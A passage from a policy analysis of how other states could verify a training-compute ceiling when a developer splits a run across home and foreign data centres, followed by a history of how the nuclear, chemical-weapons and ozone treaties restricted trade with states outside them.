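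Training runs abroad are easier to prosecute than chemical weapons production abroad in one respect. Somebody who makes a nerve agent in a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention has to be there, so the home state can prosecute only under a law that covers its nationals' conduct abroad, and about a quarter of the convention's parties report no such law. An engineer can start a training job on foreign machines from home. The order, the payment and the returned model are then all on the home state's territory, where ordinary criminal law applies and the police can seize the records. A compute agreement could require each party to make it an offence to order such a job from its territory. To escape that law, a developer would have to move its decision-makers abroad as well as the machines.

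## How could other parties show that machines abroad belong to the run?

In the example run, 400 of the 1,000 chips are in a country that admits no inspectors. A party that accuses the directing state of breaking the ceiling has to show that those chips exist, that they were training a model, and that it was the same model as the one at home. The accuser doesn't have to account for every chip, because the home site did 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and about seventy of the foreign chips, working for the whole 35 days, are enough to take the run past the 10^24 ceiling.

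Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for unfinished verification technology. That helps at the home site but not abroad, where Article X of the MIRI draft gives inspectors no right of entry, so evidence about the foreign chips has to come from records the developer keeps at home or from what outsiders can observe without the host's consent.

### Do the chips exist?

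A developer that rents 400 chips for 35 days receives a bill for 336,000 chip-hours. At the rate in the example, this is 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so one invoice could show both that the chips exist and how much compute they supplied. A developer that bought the chips will have purchase orders, shipping papers and perhaps an export filing that names the destination. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such documents as a weak check on their own, partly because a chip may pass through resellers in several countries whose records outsiders cannot inspect. But here the customer is in its home state, where a court can order it to produce its accounts.

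A site of 400 chips is hard to detect from outside. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellite images are reliable above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, because such a site needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. The threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. The 400 chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts, and their cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. Electricity records are also unreliable at this size, and they belong to a utility in the host state.

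Sales records can often identify who owns AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but has located only 15% in specific buildings. Sales records might show that a cloud company in the host state owns several thousand chips, but not who rents them.

Location checks on the chips look more promising. A server at a known address sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

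*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a quick reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. This is enough for an accuser, who can use a quick reply to a server in or near the host state to place a chip there. The check doesn't need the host government's permission, but the chip must respond, and the check can't find a chip nobody knows about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore treats location checks as an aid to an audited register of chips.

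Location checks for chips are close to ready. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. NVIDIA's existing attestation service confirms what software a chip is running but not where the chip is. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that the location schemes only produce a report, and somebody else has to act on it.

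Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a low-tech alternative. An export authority could name a chip by its serial number and ask the owner to send it to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If the right chip arrives in time, it was almost certainly in the country. An accuser could learn a good deal this way without entering a data centre, if the terms of sale require the owner to comply.

### Were they training?

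A chip's presence in the host state doesn't show what it is being used for, since the same chips can serve a chatbot's customers or simulate the weather. Cloud companies already collect useful clues for billing, including chip-hours, power draw and how the chips are networked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has used measurements like these to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a deceptive operator. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across providers, as in the example. If the provider is a subsidiary of a company in a party state, that state may be able to obtain the records, but a local provider can refuse to share them.

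Power use alone is poor evidence that machines abroad belong to the run. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, but a steady load of that size could also come from scientific computing. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training through power monitoring, and without them the other parties could hardly base an accusation on such monitoring.

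Better instruments would have to be installed next to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use, so that a verifier can compare both with the declared work. Many of these devices don't exist yet, and the host state would have to let inspectors install them. Devices installed only in the home state could still record the data that leaves the building.

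People are the remaining source of evidence. A data centre needs technicians, hardware suppliers and cooling engineers, and some of them will know which customer has kept 400 chips busy for five weeks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the simplest of their methods to set up, but say the effect depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A small site has few such people, and a technician who keeps the machines running may have no idea what they compute. Scher and colleagues give interviews only a supplementary role. A witness from the developer's own staff would be far more useful, because that person could know what both sites were doing.

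### Was it the same run?

Here the home records matter most, because the two sites have to exchange their work. Take the simplest scheme, in which the developer regularly averages the two copies of the model. If the home copy has reached H by the end of a round and the foreign copy F, the average, weighted by the number of chips at each site, is:

next starting point = 0.6 × H + 0.4 × F

If the home chips had done all the training, the next round would start at H. An inspector who has H and the actual starting point can see that they differ and can calculate F by subtraction. A log that omits the foreign site therefore has an unexplained jump at every exchange.

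This depends on H being genuine, which inspectors can test by repeating some of the computation. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method in which the developer divides the run into segments and saves the model at the start and end of each, along with a list of the data used. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these records before anyone knows which segments will be checked. Inspectors then pick some segments at random, rerun them from the saved starting points and measure how much the results differ from the recorded ones. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu (2026) combines occasional reruns of this kind with quick tests of the model's behaviour. Liu has tried the method on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, whereas the model in the example has 25 billion.

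If the home records also list the data assigned to the foreign node, inspectors can repeat a sample of the foreign segments as well. They would then know how many steps the foreign chips performed and how much compute each step took, without entering the host state. This seems to be the best available way to prove the amount of compute used. It doesn't show where the computation took place, but that doesn't matter under a whole-run rule.

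Checking a run by repeating segments of it has practical obstacles. Fast training software rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to allow a margin of error. Both sides must also trust the computers used for the check with the model and its data. *OVIG* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs, which would avoid repeating the work, as still computationally demanding and hard to use for large models. Most importantly, the verifier needs saved models and data lists from throughout the run. The MIRI draft's reporting duty applies before a run starts, so the draft would need to add a duty to keep these records.

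Other evidence can support the link but not prove it. Network records may show bursts of data to a foreign address when the model's parameters jump. A full set of parameters for the example model is 50 gigabytes, so a transfer of about that size each time would strengthen the evidence. This evidence is becoming scarcer because newer methods often exchange data up to 500 times less frequently, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Contracts and payments show that the developer had the foreign chips during the run, but the developer might have used them to serve customers.

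### Does the declared compute fit the finished model?

Suppose the directing state declares 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and other parties can examine only the finished model, whose file shows that it has 25 billion parameters. The usual estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens and by a constant. The constant is 6 in the rule of thumb and typically lies between 5 and 8, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training. The table gives the result in units of 10^24 FLOP.

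| Training tokens | Constant of 5 | Constant of 6 | Constant of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 trillion | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If the developer admits to ten trillion tokens, the declaration fails, because the lowest estimate is 1.25 and the declared 0.9 reaches only 1.17 with the European Commission's 30% margin. The accusers would then not need to find any foreign chips, since a run of that size breaks the ceiling wherever the machines are.

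The developer will therefore claim six trillion tokens, which makes the declaration fit. Nothing in the file contradicts this, because the finished parameters do not show the number of tokens. A parameter count alone is a very poor guide to compute. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reconstructs the training of several models of brain scans. One has 13 million parameters and another has 111 million, about eight and a half times as many, but the larger model took nearly 250 times the compute. The study uses an official running count of FLOP where one exists, and otherwise calculates compute from the compute per example, the batch size and the number of steps.

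Test scores don't prove that machines abroad belong to the run either. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The step from 0.9 to 1.5 is less than a doubling, and a developer with better data or a better method could get the same gain without the extra compute. The study also leaves out compute used after pre-training, which raises scores too.

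The compute used also depends on the model's design, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If this one used 15 billion of its 25 billion, training on ten trillion tokens would take 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the declaration would be accurate. Inspectors can check this because the design is visible in the file.

The check can expose a false declaration when the token count is known. Without the count, it can still catch gross understatement, such as a declaration of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that plainly needed 10^25. If the understatement is within a factor of two, as in the example, the inspectors need the data lists and step counts from the home site.

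### Who has to prove it?

In a dispute between states, whoever alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The International Court of Justice relaxed this rule somewhat in the *Corfu Channel* case, where the evidence lay in Albania's waters. The court held that a state that can't reach the evidence may rely more freely on inference, but the inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt. In the example, the directing state is the one accused but the host controls the foreign site, so even the relaxed rule doesn't fit exactly.

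If the accuser had to prove the link, the directing state would probably win. Other parties might have a record of a payment to a foreign cloud company, a technician's account of busy machines and some network traffic data. The directing state could answer that its company was serving foreign customers, and nobody could enter the building to find out. Intelligence agencies may know more, but their findings are hard for third parties to check, as Baker and colleagues observe, and governments dislike revealing how they obtained them.

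An agreement could instead require each party to declare all foreign compute under its control, much as the Additional Protocol requires states to declare nuclear research abroad. For each site, the party would list the number of chips, the hours and the purpose, and would keep the job records. If others found an undeclared site, its chips would be presumed to have worked on the developer's largest run for as long as the developer had them. For 400 chips held for 35 days, the presumed compute would be 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the directing state in breach unless it produced records showing otherwise. The accuser would have to prove only that the site existed, that the developer controlled or rented it, and for how long.

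Some current practice and proposals support putting the burden of proof on the operator. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. Compute accounting requires the operator to explain the chip-hours. Liu argues that the trainer should bear the burden because it can document a run far more cheaply than a reader can reproduce it.

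A presumption can also lead to findings against innocent parties. A company may have rented chips for an ordinary purpose from a foreign provider that now refuses to release its logs, a small office may have forgotten to declare ten chips, or a government may truly not have known about the site. Rivals could also make accusations just to see commercial records.

Most of this seems manageable if the agreement separates the two breaches. Failing to declare a site would be a minor breach, whatever the site did. The presumption about the ceiling would apply only if the undeclared chips could have carried the declared run over it, and only after the party had been given a fixed time to produce records. Ten forgotten chips would add 0.015 × 10^24 FLOP to the 0.9 × 10^24 done at home, leaving the total below the ceiling. A company whose provider won't release logs would still have a problem, but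 it could have insisted on access when it signed the contract. On balance the presumption looks like the better rule, since only the developer is likely to hold all the records.

### The case that dispersed computing can't be policed

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who works on internet governance, rejects the premise of such schemes. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) describes what we call AI as a globally integrated system of devices, networks, data and software, and his *It's Just Distributed Computing* presents it as a general function of distributed computing that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. On this view, a treaty has no separate object called AI to control. Mueller's 2025 conference abstract, also titled *Rethinking AI Governance*, concludes that proposals to govern AI tend to be infeasible or to require "extraordinary centralizations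 of power".

Others doubt compute controls for different reasons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments favour them because thresholds and shipment licences suit the way export authorities already work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the smuggling of advanced chips after the United States restricted their export, and expects controls built into chips to push rival countries towards making their own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* identifies the gap in the example, which is that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions and so weaken checks that rely on tracing hardware. It reports that experts' estimates for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

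Defenders reply that AI training depends on physical goods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares chips to enriched uranium, which governments can locate and control in a way they can't control algorithms. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that advanced training needs tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can acquire without being noticed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it is unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models on, for example, large numbers of home computers, so governments can concentrate on data centres.

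These replies answer Mueller's general claim well but the example less well, because the example involves two data centres in two countries, not a million home computers. The replies also concern models near the frontier of their time, whereas the MIRI ceiling is far below the frontier, and 1,000 chips can exceed that ceiling in under a month. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about verification, but they limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the example run is too small to be covered. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are the least mature. Metering could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread.

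The sceptics' case is strongest against schemes that try to monitor every data centre in the world. It is weaker against checking the directing state's own records, because in the example a single developer in that state chose the data, sent the jobs and combined the results, even though the chips were spread out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. One of its four groups of methods concerns covert projects, so investigators would have other leads if the records were false.

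Mueller's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. A lower ceiling brings more ordinary computing under inspection, and a duty to declare foreign chips would reach universities and small companies that will never train anything dangerous. Baker and colleagues would protect such users by overseeing only very large uses of compute. An agreement with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can't limit oversight this way and still catch the example run.

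## How did the nuclear, chemical and ozone regimes restrict trade with states outside them?

Parties to a treaty can agree not to supply states outside it. Parties to a compute agreement could use such a promise to control what a data centre in the host state receives. Governments have restricted transfers to states outside the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties for decades. It is hard to tell whether these restrictions worked, because the states outside usually faced other pressures at the same time.

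### Nuclear trade under the treaty

Article I is one of two places where the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts supply. It bars the five recognised nuclear powers from handing nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" and from helping a state without them to make them. The ban also covers recipients inside the treaty, so joining does not exempt a state from it.

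Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The rule covers exports to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. They count as non-nuclear-weapon states regardless of any nuclear weapons they have, because the treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers.

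The article doesn't define the equipment, and it covers only the material connected with a particular sale. A non-party could buy a reactor abroad and admit inspectors to it while keeping a second, home-built reactor closed to them. Engineers trained at the first could then run the second.

Fifteen supplier states began to fill the first gap in 1971, at informal meetings in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. They drew up a "trigger list", so named because exporting an item on it triggers the need for safeguards. According to a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026), a member that exports a listed item to a non-party must make sure of three things:

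- The recipient will not divert the material, or anything made from it in the facility supplied, to nuclear explosives.
- The IAEA will inspect the material and equipment.
- The recipient will not re-export the items to another non-party unless that state accepts inspections of them too.

The suppliers also wanted fair competition, since a country that insisted on inspections could lose sales to one that did not. Their rules have never been legally binding, but each member promised the others to apply them through its own export law. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) dates the two founding memoranda to 14 August 1974 and notes that the group chose to remain informal. The committee now has 39 members, all of them NPT parties. It has had to keep updating its list as technology changed, adding detail on gas centrifuges in 1984, making its largest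 expansion of the enrichment section in 1994 and most recently amending the list in November 2025.

### The suppliers' rule of 1992

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and India had promised to use peacefully. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the explosion as a main reason the major suppliers formed a second body, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Seven governments met in London in 1975, among them France, which was then outside the NPT and so had no duty under Article III.2. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and then did little until 1991.

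The Nuclear Suppliers Group became active again because of Iraq, an NPT party that had bought ordinary industrial equipment, which no list covered, and used it to build the specialised equipment that the lists did cover. At Warsaw in April 1992 the suppliers adopted a second list for such dual-use goods and a new condition for exporting items on the trigger list. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), they would no longer authorise transfers to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it had accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. This closed the second gap in Article III.2, because a state that wanted one foreign reactor now had to accept safeguards on all its reactors.

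The rule had two exceptions. Suppliers could provide what an existing facility needed to operate safely, as long as the facility was under inspection, and the rule did not apply to existing agreements and contracts. Russia used the safety exception to send fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, although most other members disagreed that it applied, and built two reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement with India. China joined the group in 2004 and later sold Pakistan more reactors, which it said an earlier agreement covered. Russia and China each decided for themselves whether an exception applied.

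IAEA inspectors check the recipients of nuclear exports, but nobody inspects the suppliers. Suppliers tell one another when they refuse a dual-use licence, so that a second supplier will consult the first before approving the same sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of itself, reproduced in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), explains that members don't decide on licences collectively. Each government applies the group's guidelines through its own law, and the group changes them only by consensus.

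The group had 27 participating countries in the year of the Warsaw meeting (Hansard, 1992). It now has 48, which means far more of the world's possible suppliers apply the rule than when it began. The list of recipients that have to meet the condition hasn't changed much.

### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule, adopting a United States draft by consensus (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). India remained outside the NPT and kept its weapons, but members could now sell it trigger-list items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards.

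In return, the group took note of steps that India had taken or promised. According to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India would separate its civil and military facilities and declare the civil ones to the IAEA. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and refrain from transferring technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists influencing the "non-proliferation commitments and actions" of all states among the exception's aims.

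The last dispute in Vienna was about what would happen if India tested another bomb. According to Pacific Forum (2019), some governments wanted the text to end all cooperation automatically after a test, and Austria and Ireland held out longest. A statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, helped persuade them. The final text makes no direct reference to future tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). It provides for members to meet if any of them thinks circumstances require it. Any government could still stop its own sales after a test, but a joint cut-off would need consensus, so a supplier with contracts in India could block it.

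*Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) makes the simplest argument for the exception, welcoming the resumption of civil nuclear cooperation as a way to meet India's energy and development needs. Supporters also argued that India had not passed its technology to others, and that the deal would bring more of its reactors under inspection, which they considered better than no inspection if India was going to stay outside the treaty anyway.

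Critics said that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of joining the NPT without joining. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), written on the day of the decision, called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) argued that the exemption broke the rules of the NPT and objected to American pressure on six governments that had opposed it. WILPF's legal argument is doubtful, because Article III.2 requires safeguards only on what a party supplies, and the exemption kept those. The complaint that it was unfair to give India this benefit outside the treaty is stronger. Critics also warned that foreign fuel for civil reactors would leave India more of its own scarce uranium for bombs, which inspections of the civil reactors could not prevent.

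The two sides disagreed partly about the purpose of the 1992 rule. If it was meant to bring India into the NPT, it had failed for 16 years and suppliers lost little by giving it up. But its value did not depend on India's response if it was meant to reassure the 189 states that had ratified the treaty, nearly all of which had given up the option of nuclear weapons. Later events haven't settled the matter. No state has left the NPT over the exemption. India has not tested a weapon since 1998, but it had already observed its moratorium for ten years before the deal.

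The exemption also brought fewer reactors than its supporters expected. India could import uranium for its safeguarded reactors, but a 2010 law exposed equipment suppliers to heavy liability for accidents, and private foreign companies stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026). India has since eased that law. India still wants to join the suppliers' group, and Slovakia recently repeated its support, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

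### Inspections in Taiwan

Inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades, although the treaty's members don't recognise it as a party. Its government ratified the NPT in 1970 as the Republic of China. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and the IAEA soon followed. Inspections continued under a 1971 arrangement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. Taiwan later accepted the wider access for inspectors under the Additional Protocol. Suppliers therefore treated it as meeting the 1992 condition, and its power stations could keep buying fuel.

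Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working towards a weapon. The United States pressed it to stop suspicious research in the 1970s, and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States. Taiwan then shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme. It depended on the United States for reactors and fuel, so losing that supply was a real threat. But it also depended on the United States for its defence, which would have given the United States great influence even if it had sold Taiwan no uranium.

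The arrangement worked because Taiwan had to admit inspectors to buy goods it wanted. A host state that can buy the same goods elsewhere does not have this reason to admit inspectors.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and built the country's enrichment plant, largely with parts and machines bought from private companies in Europe. Many of these sales broke no export law at the time, because each part by itself looked like an ordinary engineering part.

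From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. A workshop in Malaysia made some of them, and traders in Dubai shipped the parts under false descriptions. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on British and American intelligence, diverted the ship *BBC China* and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

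The supply rules failed at several points. Pakistan was in neither the NPT nor the suppliers' group, so no agreement restricted what it sold. Malaysia was an NPT party, but it was not in the group and had no export law that covered the parts. The buyers were NPT parties, so a rule that denied goods only to states outside the treaty would not have stopped the sales. The network also traded in drawings, which customs officers would not find.

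In 2004 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1540, required all states, including those outside the supplier groups, to control exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction. The same year, the suppliers' group adopted a "catch-all" clause, which lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear weapon. These changes shifted attention from the buyer's treaty status to its intended use of the goods. A government can refuse a sale on those grounds only if it knows or suspects the purpose, and the officials who intercepted the Libyan shipment relied on intelligence agents, not licence applications.

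### Did the nuclear rules work?

The supply rules kept India short of uranium. Before 2008 its reactors ran far below capacity as a result, in some years at little more than half, and output recovered after imports resumed. The suppliers' group also reports that almost all the licences its members have refused were for states with unsafeguarded programmes, and very few were for NPT parties. This count is the group's own, and it leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

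Trade restrictions did not stop India or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. They probably slowed both programmes and made them more expensive, but nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe how the programmes would have gone with free access to foreign suppliers.

There is less evidence that the rules drew states into the treaty. About 190 states are parties today. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. About 140 had joined before the Warsaw meeting, when an outsider could still buy a reactor by accepting inspectors at that reactor alone. In December 1991, four months before the rule, Argentina and Brazil agreed to open facilities they had kept closed to inspectors. They may have expected the suppliers to tighten their terms, but both had also replaced military governments with elected ones and ended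 their rivalry. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its bombs, as apartheid and the Cold War were ending. India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states with the strongest reasons to want weapons, have still not joined more than 30 years after the rule took effect.

### Three schedules of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, has stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. It sorts the chemicals that it monitors into three schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two staff members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describe how they differ:

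| Schedule | Use outside weapons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), dimethyl methylphosphonate (flame retardant) |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) |

The schedules also include precursors, the chemicals from which somebody could make a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is one step away from mustard gas.

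The Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* has banned parties from sending Schedule 1 chemicals to non-party states, and from working with those chemicals there, since the convention took effect. When one party transfers these chemicals to another, both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. The only exception is for tiny medical samples of the toxin saxitoxin, which they may report on the day of the transfer.

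For three years, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if its government certified in writing what they were for. From 29 April 2000, parties could neither sell these chemicals to non-parties nor buy from them. The parties later exempted products that contain only small amounts of a Schedule 2 chemical, and consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

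The Chemical Weapons Convention never banned exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, but it requires the exporting party to obtain a certificate from the recipient state. In it, the recipient state confirms that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred onward, and lists their types and quantities, their end uses, and the name and address of each end user. The parties were to consider stricter measures after five years, but the certificate is still the rule.

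The United States goes further than the convention requires for some of these sales. Its export regulations require a licence to export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party without the certificate, and officials will generally refuse the licence (eCFR, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, 2026). One certificate can cover many shipments to the same buyer, up to the stated quantity (eCFR, *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, 2026). The exporter has until seven days after the export to send the government a copy, and the chemicals may have arrived by then.

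The regulations name agencies in Israel and Taiwan that may issue such certificates. Taiwan can't join the convention, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Its companies can buy Schedule 3 chemicals from parties with a certificate from its government, but they can't buy Schedule 2 chemicals, because that ban has no exemption for a place that would accept inspectors. The nuclear rules left Taiwan a way to trade that the chemical rules largely lack, even though its government had equally little choice about its status under both.

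### Checking the chemical trade, and its effects

The OPCW checks trade mostly by comparing declarations. Parties declare each year how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they imported and exported, and which countries they traded with. When the importer's and exporter's figures don't match, the OPCW writes to both governments. Mismatches are a long-standing problem, which Rautenbach and Kumar attribute to weak national laws, traders and customs officers who don't know the rules, different ways of counting mixtures, goods that leave in December and arrive in January, and clerical mistakes.

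Comparing export and import declarations doesn't work for trade with non-parties, because they declare nothing. If a party reports sending 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Israel, there is no Israeli import figure to check it against. Inspectors can visit the exporting plant but have no right to visit the buyer. The end-use certificate gives the exporter's government a written commitment to cite against the recipient later, but it doesn't show what happened to the chemical.

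Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures helped to prevent proliferation and promote membership, but they offer no data on either effect. Membership has grown from 87 states on the first day to 193. The delayed ban covered most chemical-producing countries quickly and now affects only four states. Some of the growth in membership would probably have happened without any trade rule, since most of the countries that joined later had no chemical weapons and little chemical trade to lose.

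The best evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with non-members drew a state in comes from the United States. Before the Senate voted on ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty and warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed outside. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it entered into force. The estimate was the industry's own and senators had many other reasons for their votes, but the companies expected the ban to cost them money, and their support helped the treaty's backers politically.

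In other cases the trade rules seem to have had little effect. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt has not signed. Both have chemical industries but have accepted the commercial cost of staying out because of concerns about each other's weapons and regional security.

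The Chemical Weapons Convention plausibly reduced supply to non-parties, but the effect is hard to measure. In the 1980s Iraq made mustard gas from thiodiglycol bought from Western companies. The convention would make such a sale to a non-party unlawful. But many Western governments had already tightened their export laws after Iraq used the gas, so the convention required what some suppliers were already doing.

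### Trade with states outside the ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 and in force since 1 January 1989, limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that producers would move to countries outside the agreement and sell the same goods back to countries inside it. The protocol therefore banned its parties from importing these substances from non-parties before it banned exports to them.

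Article 4 first banned imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties, starting on 1 January 1990, and then exports to them, starting on 1 January 1993. Later amendments added other substances, each with its own date. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, gives 1 January 2004 for HCFCs, the next generation of refrigerants. The trade ban on their successors, the HFCs, which harm the climate but not the ozone layer, will not start until 2033.

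Parties also stopped importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, in 1993. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, and concluded in Decision V/17, listed in UNEP's index of the parties' decisions, that such a ban was not feasible. For example, manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents, which left no trace that a customs laboratory could find in the finished board. Similarly, a trained AI model's parameters don't reveal where the computation took place.

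The protocol also defined a party's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports, so a state that exported part of what it made had more room under its limit. But from 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, according to an official East German copy of the 1987 text (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989).

Suppose a party produces 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30, of which 20 go to non-parties. Under the general formula, production plus imports minus exports, its consumption is 80 tonnes. With the exception it is 100 tonnes, because only the 10 tonnes exported to another party are subtracted. The exporter therefore had to count substances that no other party would count, which is close to the whole-run rule for training compute.

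Under UNEP's original *Article 4*, the outright ban on exports to non-parties bound only developing countries that had extra time to comply, while other parties had the counting rule. The 1990 London amendment extended the ban to all parties.

The rules on technology exports are less strict. Parties undertake "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using the substances, and to refrain from new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. These limits do not apply to equipment for recycling or destroying the substances, or for developing alternatives.

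A non-party could escape the trade bans without joining. Under paragraph 8, the parties may allow trade with it if their meeting decides that it fully complies with the limits and the trade rules, and if it has reported its data. The exemption did not require inspections. For the substances added in London, according to an official note by the Global Atmosphere Division, a state that had not ratified the amendment had until 31 March 1993 to notify the secretariat that it complied and to supply data, or the ban would apply to it.

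Under paragraph 9, a state that hasn't accepted the limits for a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance, even if it joined the protocol years ago. Each new amendment therefore put members that were slow to ratify it at risk of trade restrictions.

Governments check the ozone rules mainly through annual reports of production, imports and exports. Customs records are easier to compare because parties must now license imports and exports, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. This requirement followed the smuggling of large amounts of CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s. Much of the smuggled supply was made legally in other party states, and bans on trade with non-parties did nothing to stop it. Scientists can also check the world total independently by measuring the substances in the air, but tracing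 them to a country takes much longer.

### Why states joined the ozone agreement

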